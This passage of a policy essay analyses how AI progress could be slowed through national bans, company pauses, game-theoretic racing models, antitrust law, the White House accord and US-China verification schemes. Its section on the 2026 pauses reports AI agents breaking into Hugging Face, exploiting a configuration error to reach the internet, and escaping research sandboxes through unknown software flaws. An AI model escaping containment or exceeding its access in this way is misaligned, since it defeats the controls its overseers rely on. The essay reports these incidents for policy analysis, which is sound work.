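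The 50% figure probably overstates how much programmers needed ChatGPT, which was only four months old. Part of the fall may reflect time spent looking for workarounds. In a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

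Both studies measure effects on users, and neither can show how a ban affects frontier development. Researchers could compare Italian programmers with French or German ones, but frontier development is a single worldwide process, so there is no unaffected case to compare it with. OpenAI lost one national market for four weeks, at a time when most people used ChatGPT for free. Programmers now rely on AI much more heavily, so a similar ban might do more damage to their work without slowing frontier development.

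### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have also held products back from the EU for much longer than four weeks:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
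| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | under 3 months |

Regulation explains some of these gaps better than others. Ireland's data protection authority objected to Google's plans for Bard and to Meta's plan to train on Europeans' public posts. Apple blamed EU competition law. Companies also launch products in stages for ordinary commercial reasons, so the whole of each gap cannot be attributed to European rules.

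The companies kept building new models during even the longest gaps. Anthropic developed and released the Claude 3 family while its chatbot was still unavailable in the EU. Meta postponed using European posts as training data, which shows that privacy law can restrict training directly, but it kept training on other data.

### Where use is hard to control

Restrictions on how people use AI are hard to enforce because there are hundreds of millions of users, many of whom can hide what they are doing. Employees often use AI without permission. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 *Work Trend Index* surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries, and 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. Microsoft sells AI to employers and had an interest in the result, but even half that share would be hard to police.

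Users can also reach a foreign service through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but people there use them through such networks and resellers.

Open-weight models are even harder to restrict. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall the copies, and a company in another country can run it for people who lack the hardware. According to The Blaze, the American review framework exempts these models. The best of them are only months behind the frontier, so a strict ban on the leading services would push determined users to less capable models rather than stop them from using AI.

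These problems matter less if the aim is to reduce developers' revenue. Private users who evade a ban bring in little money compared with large firms, and large firms mostly obey the law. Banks and hospitals already have regulators who can inspect their records, and they face lawsuits if something goes wrong. A regulator could write to Anthropic's 250 or so largest customers in a day. After the Fable 5 order, National Law Review published guidance telling companies to search their software for any hidden route to the suspended models, including automatic fallbacks.

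A service is also much easier to control at its source. Italy could only make OpenAI block people who appeared to be in Italy, and many got around the block. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide, so people could not regain access by using a virtual private network. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the model, but the government needed to write to only one company. Only the developer's home government can count on this kind of compliance, and only for models whose weights the developer has not published.

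A government without frontier developers can still use the size of its market to influence what they sell. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a company that has to test a model for the EU will often sell the same tested model everywhere. The scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Italy had a similar effect on a smaller scale when OpenAI gave people across Europe, not just in Italy, the right to object to the use of their data in training.

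But a company can also leave a market rather than comply with its rules. In September 2024 Meta refused to license its new Llama models that handle images to companies based in the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. Developers will accept paperwork and testing to keep European customers. If the EU instead demanded that they slow their research, each would weigh its European revenue against the risk of falling behind its rivals, and several might sell Europe an older model.

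## What companies decide for themselves

A developer can slow its own research without waiting for a law. Its managers decide how much compute researchers get, whether a training run goes ahead, when a finished model comes out and who may use it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used some of these powers because of safety concerns.

The company decision with the largest effect may be how to divide compute between research and customers. Anthropic put at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 into research and internal use. If it moved half of that to customers, its research compute would halve. By the delay rule, it would fall about seven months behind its planned path, or two to three months if methods kept improving without the compute. Anthropic says demand exceeds its supply, so it could probably sell much of the freed capacity. It would not need to announce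 the change, and outsiders might learn of it only months later, from its accounts.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. It also slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On 18 August, Axios described a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

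The second pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, after one of them had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It also stopped running these models internally, so its researchers could not use their best AI assistants.

During an 11-day pause in training its frontier models, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded by finding unknown flaws in open-source software, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut its training environments off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October.

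OpenAI itself judged when it was safe to restart training. It published its explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

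Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the company's limits in internal tests. But OpenAI was training frontier models again three days later.

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By November its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned in September.

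### How much a pause of a few weeks can do

Under the delay rule, a developer whose research compute does not grow for 11 days falls 11 days behind. Stopping all research for 11 days delays it by no more than that, and chips that arrive during the pause help it catch up later. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so they delayed the company by less than a month. The actual delay was probably much shorter, because the August pause covered only part of its research. If that pause halved OpenAI's usual progress for two weeks, it delayed the company by one week.

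The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, or about one point every 25 days. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra came out after the August pause and scored 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, slightly above Epoch's trend. The pause is therefore not visible in the index, but an effect of half a point would be almost impossible to see because the best score changes only when a new model beats it.

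The effect on the frontier was smaller still, because OpenAI's rivals kept working. If the leading company pauses for four weeks and the next is three weeks behind, the frontier is delayed by three weeks. A pause by a company that is not in the lead does not delay the frontier.

Short pauses are also fairly cheap. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, or $1.5 billion for every 11 days. If two thirds of that goes to research, as at Anthropic, stopping all research for 11 days would leave about $1 billion of compute idle. A company of OpenAI's size can afford this once or twice a year. It would worry much more about losing customers and investors in a six-month pause.

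### Why each company gains by continuing alone

Developers may all prefer a slower race and still be unwilling to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models this as a game between three companies, each of which chooses a share of its compute for research. One company's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

H is the total danger the three companies create, so the first term is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe that would destroy them all. T is the number of months the company takes to get through Gan's capability range, and r is a discount of 0.25% a month for waiting. Π is a prize for commercial leadership, p is the company's chance of winning it, and B is the value of the rest of its business. Gan sets Π at three times B. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

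A racing company in this model puts 50% of its compute into research and takes 18 months. If the three companies could bind each other, they would choose just 0.06% and take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they all race and 6% if they all slow down. With these numbers, one company's payoff, as a multiple of B, is:

| | Both rivals slow down | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 1.6 | 0.3 |
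| The company races | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Each company gets three times as much if all the companies slow down as it does if they all race. Yet each gets more by racing, whatever its rivals do. If its rivals slow down, racing raises its chance of the prize from a third to 96%, which more than makes up for the risk of catastrophe rising from 6% to 39%. If its rivals race, slowing down cuts that risk from 75% to 61% but leaves the company with almost no chance of the prize.

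The 75% risk estimate comes from the AI Futures Project and is much higher than most estimates. When Gan refits the model to a 25% risk, the four payoffs keep the same order, but the gain from breaking away while the others slow down falls from about 41% to 9%. A modest penalty might then be enough to sustain an agreement.

Gan assumes that companies race at 50% and then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The result therefore cannot show that real companies race because of a prize. The model's payoffs also leave out customers' fees and any harm to people outside the industry. An executive who cared about that harm would find slowing down more attractive than the table suggests.

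The model is more useful for showing how little one company can slow progress. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs only from 50% to 35%, because they have one fewer serious competitor to beat. They then get through the capability range in about 20 months instead of 18, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. A company that almost entirely gave up frontier research would therefore delay the frontier by two months. Cutting its research share to 5% would delay it by about three weeks.

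The number of competitors matters more. Two racing companies would take about 28 months, three would take 18, and four or five would take just under 15. This result depends on the industry's total danger at a given pace staying the same however many companies there are. If every new company adds its own danger, companies may do less research as their number grows.

### When companies can watch each other

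In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety research steadily raises a safety threshold, and disaster becomes possible only when the better of the two companies' AI models exceeds it.

Under these rules, the companies can sometimes slow down without a government. They do this by advancing together along the threshold. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, so neither expects to keep a lead for long. The companies still race when the risk of disaster is low, but racing is no longer a stable outcome when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or slowing down can last, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

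That middle case is the best argument for talks between companies, since a credible public commitment could change expectations without changing anyone's profits. But such a commitment works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide new capabilities until release, because it can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Frontier developers do have a delay between building a model and releasing it publicly. For example, two months passed between Anthropic's first Mythos model and the public Claude Fable 5.

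Companies also need to believe in the danger. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which a company always earns more in the current round by developing unsafely. It earns 2.4 instead of 1.0 if its rival develops safely, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival does not. Two companies that both develop unsafely also earn more than two that both develop safely, 2.0 each compared with 1.0. Unsafe development hurts a company only later, through a growing risk of a setback. A company that thinks this risk is small has no reason to want an agreement.

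### From pledges to calls for coordination

Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This rule makes sense for a company facing the payoffs in the table, since a company well ahead can pause and still come first. It also means the commitment will rarely apply. First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed hands at least twice between September and November.

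In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter is not binding. The Institute for Progress points out that the letter gives no detailed case for its claims and that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

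On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing a three-step plan. Companies would first give independent evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access. They would then coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would later cooperate across borders. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. According to Gan, Amodei thinks slowing down could give safety researchers another year or two. That is far more than any company has gained by pausing alone. But he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes.

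ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Zuckerberg thought an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and gave Meta's own delay as an example of what a company can do by itself. His position matters even if Meta is not in the lead, because in Gan's model a single company that keeps racing while the other two slow down still gets through the capability range in 18 months, so their slowdown does not delay the frontier.

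### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or hold back innovation. A company may still legally slow down on its own, and companies may lobby together for a rule that would slow them all.

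A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires judges to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standards against the harm to competition, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial.

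Amodei wants the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal view that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes a similar complaint from Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, who objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules.

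Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could be very profitable. Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion on compute for research and internal use in the first half of 2026 and made an operating loss of $0.7 billion. If all developers had agreed to halve such spending, and Anthropic could have cancelled the compute, it would have made more than $2 billion in profit. Under a pacing agreement, unlike in an ordinary cartel, companies might serve more customers with today's models. But those customers would wait longer for better models, and if regulation came with the agreement, rivals outside it might find it harder to enter the market.

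How much cooperation antitrust law already allows is less clear than either side suggests. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust head, also thinks existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. The closest precedent is a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

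Companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw, but an agreement on how much research to do would be legally risky. Whether coordinated slowing needs special protection was still an open question on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about it.

### Investors and share offerings

Investors can make slowing down expensive even where it is legal. *Who Can Say No?* argues that investors in frontier developers are betting on speed, because the companies have signed compute contracts that run for years. Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted compute whether or not its researchers use it, and it has also had to answer to public shareholders since November. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public too. A company that announced a long pause just before an offering would probably get a lower price for its shares.

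Directors also owe duties to shareholders, which Holland & Knight lists among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. These duties are probably a smaller obstacle than the share price. American courts give directors wide discretion over business strategy, and a board could reasonably conclude that an uncontrolled model would harm shareholders more than a delay would. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

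An agreement that covered every developer would ease some of this pressure, because investors could no longer move their money to a company that was still racing. They might object anyway if they had paid a price based on expecting much better models by a certain date.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's AI company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

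The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on the pace of research. At a meeting on 3 December, the government and the companies added dates:

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
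| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates come from a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They make the promises easier to check, but the accord gives the government no way to punish a company that misses a date. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face legal action for deceiving consumers or investors, but one that admitted it was late would probably face only embarrassment. Congress could make audits compulsory, and Lori Trahan's new draft of the FRONTIER Act would require some, according to Lau and colleagues.

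Better safety work could speed up the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, raising the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Companies respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and they reach the end of the capability range about two months sooner. The size of this effect is unrealistic, because these shares leave no compute for customers. But the reasoning is plausible, since a company that trusts its safeguards has less reason to wait. The accord may therefore make frontier AI safer without delaying it.

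### How a government could make an agreement possible

The smallest step would be to tell companies what they may discuss. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to sue, and according to Mondaq, the department is reportedly considering new guidance. This would help with evaluations and shared warnings. It would give less protection to an agreement on pace, because states and private parties can also sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Only Congress could remove that risk, either by exempting such agreements or by setting the pace itself, for example by requiring every developer to limit its research compute, so that companies would not need an agreement.

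A government could also make cheating easier to detect. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, a company gains an advantage by secretly speeding up, so a promise to slow down is worth little unless someone can check it. Evaluators inside each company could report how capable its unreleased models are, which would remove much of the advantage of secrecy. *Who Can Say No?* gives the Cold War example of American and Soviet inspectors, who could visit the other side's missile sites from 1987. American companies trust each other more than those governments did, but software is much easier to hide than missiles.

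Some agreements would need hardly any inspection. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a minimum gap between each company's frontier releases. The gap would grow by two weeks after every release until it reached a ceiling, such as 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone could check the release dates, and companies could shorten the gaps again if one of them cheated. But like government reviews before release, the agreement would make customers wait longer for each new model while barely slowing research inside the companies.

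To delay the frontier, an agreement would have to cover research compute, which outsiders cannot see without access to each company's records, and include every developer close to the lead. An American president could bring the American developers together, as the accord showed, and could enforce their agreement if Congress passed a law.

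## What happens abroad when one country slows down

An American law could bind every developer close to the lead, but it could not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. If American research slowed and Chinese research did not, Chinese developers would narrow the gap and might eventually overtake American ones. How soon depends on how much of their progress comes from American work, because developers who learn mainly from the leader have less to learn when the leader slows.

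### How a follower catches up

Gan models a leading country and a follower. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. Until then, the follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that spillover closes each month. Spillover is knowledge that passes from the leader to those behind it, through papers, copied methods, distillation or theft. When the leader stops, the follower's own research continues, but spillover fades as the gap closes. The gap reaches zero after

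catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G / a

The ratio u compares spillover with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the raw lead is G / (a + δ × G), and so

catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the raw lead is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. Just before the leader stops, spillover therefore supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. After that, the follower closes roughly 70% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

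Nobody has measured the 12 months or the 80%. The 12 months are a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which also puts the American raw lead over China at four to eight months. The 80% follows from those figures by arithmetic, and it changes a lot within the group's own range:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time | Spillover's share of the follower's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 80% |
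| 8 months | 12 months | 58% |

The Institute for Progress estimates the lead at about eight months, which would put the share at the bottom of the table.

### How much China learns from American developers

Some evidence suggests that spillover is large. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation comes from a competitor, and it shows how hard the developers tried to copy Claude rather than how much they gained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of how fast followers' compute needs fall also fits with large spillover.

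Chinese developers also produce new methods. In 2024 DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate answers, and GRPO, a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that researchers outside China have since adopted. Spillover therefore runs in both directions, although Gan's model includes only spillover from leader to follower.

A comparison with China's compute suggests that 80% is too high. That figure requires the follower's own research to run at only 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. In Gan's model, speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a country would reach 13% with just 1.7% of the leader's compute. But the Institute for Progress estimates that China has about a tenth of America's usable compute. In the model, that would give China about 32% of the leader's speed.

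Gan also calculates catch-up times for stronger followers. With the lead still at six months, a follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42% catches up in 7.6. China, with a tenth of the compute, would fall between the two, at eight or nine months, with spillover supplying a little over half of its progress. The best Chinese developer may have much less than a tenth of the compute of the best American one, so 8 to 12 months is a reasonable working range for the catch-up time.

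### How slowly the leader can go

A leading country can slow down and still keep its lead indefinitely, provided it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. The gap may shrink but never closes, because spillover from the leader falls to zero as the follower catches up.

In Gan's main case, the leader needs to devote only about 0.86% of its compute to capability research to avoid being overtaken. The 5% share in the AI Futures Project's plan is well above that. If Gan's three American companies could bind each other, they would choose a share of 0.06%, and the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

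The minimum share of compute that America must spend on research to keep its lead is much higher if China's research is stronger. Suppose China has a tenth of America's compute and spends half of it on research. That equals 5% of America's compute, so an American research share of 5% would only just keep the lead. A 5% share delays the end of Gan's capability range by about 15 months, so this is the longest delay that preserves the lead. In the main case, where the follower is weaker, the longest such delay is about 29 months.

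A leader this close to the minimum has hardly any time to react. Even with a 5% share and the weaker follower, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 4.5 months at its lowest. Within that time, the American government would have to notice a Chinese advance, lift the limits and get research moving again, and it may know little about China's unreleased models.

A country that pauses could lose the lead and later regain it. In Gan's main case, if the leader stops for 36 months, the follower, China, passes it after 12 months but then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts with far more compute than it had before and still reaches the end of the range first, in month 39.6 instead of month 18. The frontier therefore reaches that point almost 22 months late, even though only one country stopped. Both the leader's recovery and the delay depend heavily on China's own research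 being weak, and China would have the best models in the world for about two years.

### The fear of losing to China

American officials regard even a temporary loss of the lead as dangerous. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November, "We must stay ahead," according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He blamed Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and called continuing to work at the frontier the best defence. A country with the strongest models might also use them for espionage or weapons long before either side reached the end of Gan's range.

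The AI Futures Project argues that the United States should slow down even without Chinese cooperation. Chinese companies would then slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. China might also choose to follow, since it wants AI to be safe, and if it did not, the United States could speed up again.

The group's best argument is that American developers cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they raced to build a very powerful model, China could steal it almost at once. If developers slowed down while they improved their security, the United States might have a larger lead later, when it mattered more. The argument depends on developers using the time for security.

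Gan's results support efforts to reduce spillover. Halving spillover lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might do, adds only a month and a half. Gan does not estimate the cost of either change or assess whether a government could achieve it.

The design of a slowdown also matters, because some domestic rules make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. Gan's figures for the global chance of catastrophe start from a 75% risk for the leader alone:

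| Leader's rule | Global risk if danger ends when one country finishes | Part of it from the follower | Global risk if danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Minimum age for models that do research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
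| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

All of these rules make the leader safer when it is considered alone. The risk ceiling, for example, cuts its own risk from 75% to 65%. But unlike a fixed research share, the ceiling and the age limit slow the leader mainly once its models are highly capable. The follower, which has no such rule, can then almost catch up while both countries have very dangerous models.

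This is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project, which prefers the risk ceiling partly because it slows progress late. The percentages rest on a very high estimate of risk, so the ranking is more useful. The second column also assumes that the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe, perhaps by using its own AI for defence. If it cannot, slowing one country removes little of the danger.

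### Whether research would move abroad

American limits could also send research to other countries. Researchers have measured the effects of an earlier American limit on stem-cell science. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Companies, charities and state governments could still pay for work on new ones.

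In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used citations to trace research that built on the field's earlier papers. They compared American output with other countries' output before and after the change, and found that American output fell 35 to 40% short of what they expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, mainly through researchers at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners.

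If American output had stayed that far below its expected level for two full years, the country would have lost eight to ten months of work. The world lost less because foreign laboratories kept working. The restriction therefore changed who did the research and whom they worked with, as well as how much Americans did.

A funding limit like this would hardly affect frontier AI, because private companies fund it. A ban on certain research would be much stricter, and companies would have more reason to avoid it. Google already does a good deal of its AI research in London, and staff of a restricted company could join a foreign one.

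Frontier AI research would probably be harder to move abroad than stem-cell research, as long as the United States controlled the supply of chips. Frontier work requires more than ordinary laboratory equipment. It needs huge numbers of chips, most of which are in the United States or belong to American companies. Congress could apply its rules to American companies' research anywhere in the world, and export controls could keep chips from new foreign developers. Research on methods would be easier to move because it needs fewer chips.

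### What an agreement between two countries adds

An agreement with China would mainly allow a longer slowdown. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries reduces the global risk to 27%, only slightly below the 29% if the leader pauses alone. But the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for longer, which a joint pause avoids. A 24-month joint pause reduces the risk to 7%, again assuming that danger ends when the first country finishes. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that the United States can gain at most about a year by itself, but that an agreement could gain years or even decades.

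Each government would still be tempted to cheat. Gan gives every outcome a value, the same for both countries:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each of the two governments does better by advancing, whatever the other does, like the American companies in Gan's model of domestic competition. But no legislature has authority over both governments to enforce an agreement to slow down.

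Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the temptation may be weaker than this. Suppose a government expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the government should rush too, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives it more influence over the result. If the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so holding back may be better even without a treaty. Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, and a government that announces that its rival will certainly cheat makes cheating more likely.

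Carlsmith's version requires leaders who take extinction seriously. A government that sees little danger will race no matter what its rival does. After Shenzhen, President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, which is short for "super intelligence". His remark suggests that Gan's table is closer to the US government's current view.

### Why an agreement weakens as compute grows

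In Gan's example, the two countries plan a 36-month pause and pay for monitoring that might detect a secret programme. If one catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own research, and the cheating country ends up with 1.0, the same as in an open race, instead of 3.2.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat without being very reliable. A 32% chance of discovering a cheating country before it catches up is enough, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the value of complying. But this only makes cheating unprofitable on average, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either would be willing to pay for in the example.

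The agreement becomes harder to sustain as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. A secret programme that starts in the second year has more compute than one that starts in the first, so it catches up sooner. Inspectors must find it in less time, which costs more, until the cost exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating:

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
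|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so cooperation holds until month 18.9. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed by then, and a government that watched only the gap would miss the problem. Different terms or conditions move the date:

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
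|---|---|
| No change | month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Restarting research takes two months | month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until the pause is so close to its scheduled end that a secret programme no longer has time to catch up.

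If the two countries also stopped adding compute, a secret programme would be no faster in the second year than in the first. A freeze on chips and data centres would therefore make the agreement last much longer, although a country that cheated could still improve its methods. The last row suggests that an agreement is easier to reach while the United States has far more compute than China, which gives some support to the view that export controls help prepare for a deal.

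The model is better evidence that agreements weaken over time than of when any particular one would fail, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the values without evidence and assumed that governments see less danger in a race than the model's own 75% risk implies. If governments accepted that risk in full, cooperation would hold only from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, the leader would find racing too dangerous to resume, so its threat to restart would not be credible. If the risk were 25%, cooperation would end almost immediately unless monitoring were cheaper.

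### What inspectors could check

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario proposes a detailed agreement called Plan A. Under it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited ones. Researchers publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to spot and removes much of the reward for secret improvements.

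The planned five-year pause is much longer than any pause in Gan's example, and chips that developers cannot use for research would accumulate throughout it. The AI Futures Project warns that these chips could cause an extremely fast burst of progress if the agreement collapsed. It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy computing capacity if the other side breaks the agreement. Carlsmith mentions the related idea of building approved data centres where the other country could attack them. An attack would risk war, and the threat might work because of that risk.

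Preparation would make an agreement less disruptive. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop network taps and ways to convert data centres to inference-only use. Without such tools, the two countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips at first, including those that serve customers.

Inspectors would have much more trouble with research on methods. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. If the compute needed instead falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for the recent rate, these times shorten to one and two years. A small secret project would probably improve its methods more slowly than the whole industry does today, unless AI did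 much of the work.

Finding every hidden AI project would require frightening levels of surveillance. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning such weapons, and laboratories are easier to find than code. Carlsmith still thinks that a broad coalition could control compute well enough to prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years.

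Restarting research could cause another dispute. To show that its next model was safe, an American developer might have to reveal how the model worked. If Chinese officials sat on the international body that judged the evidence, US officials would assume that the developer's secrets would reach its Chinese competitors. A domestic regulator can keep one company's secrets from another, but rival governments have no neutral body they both trust to do this. An agreement that only stops research postpones the problem but leaves no clear way to end the pause.

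### Where the talks stand after Shenzhen

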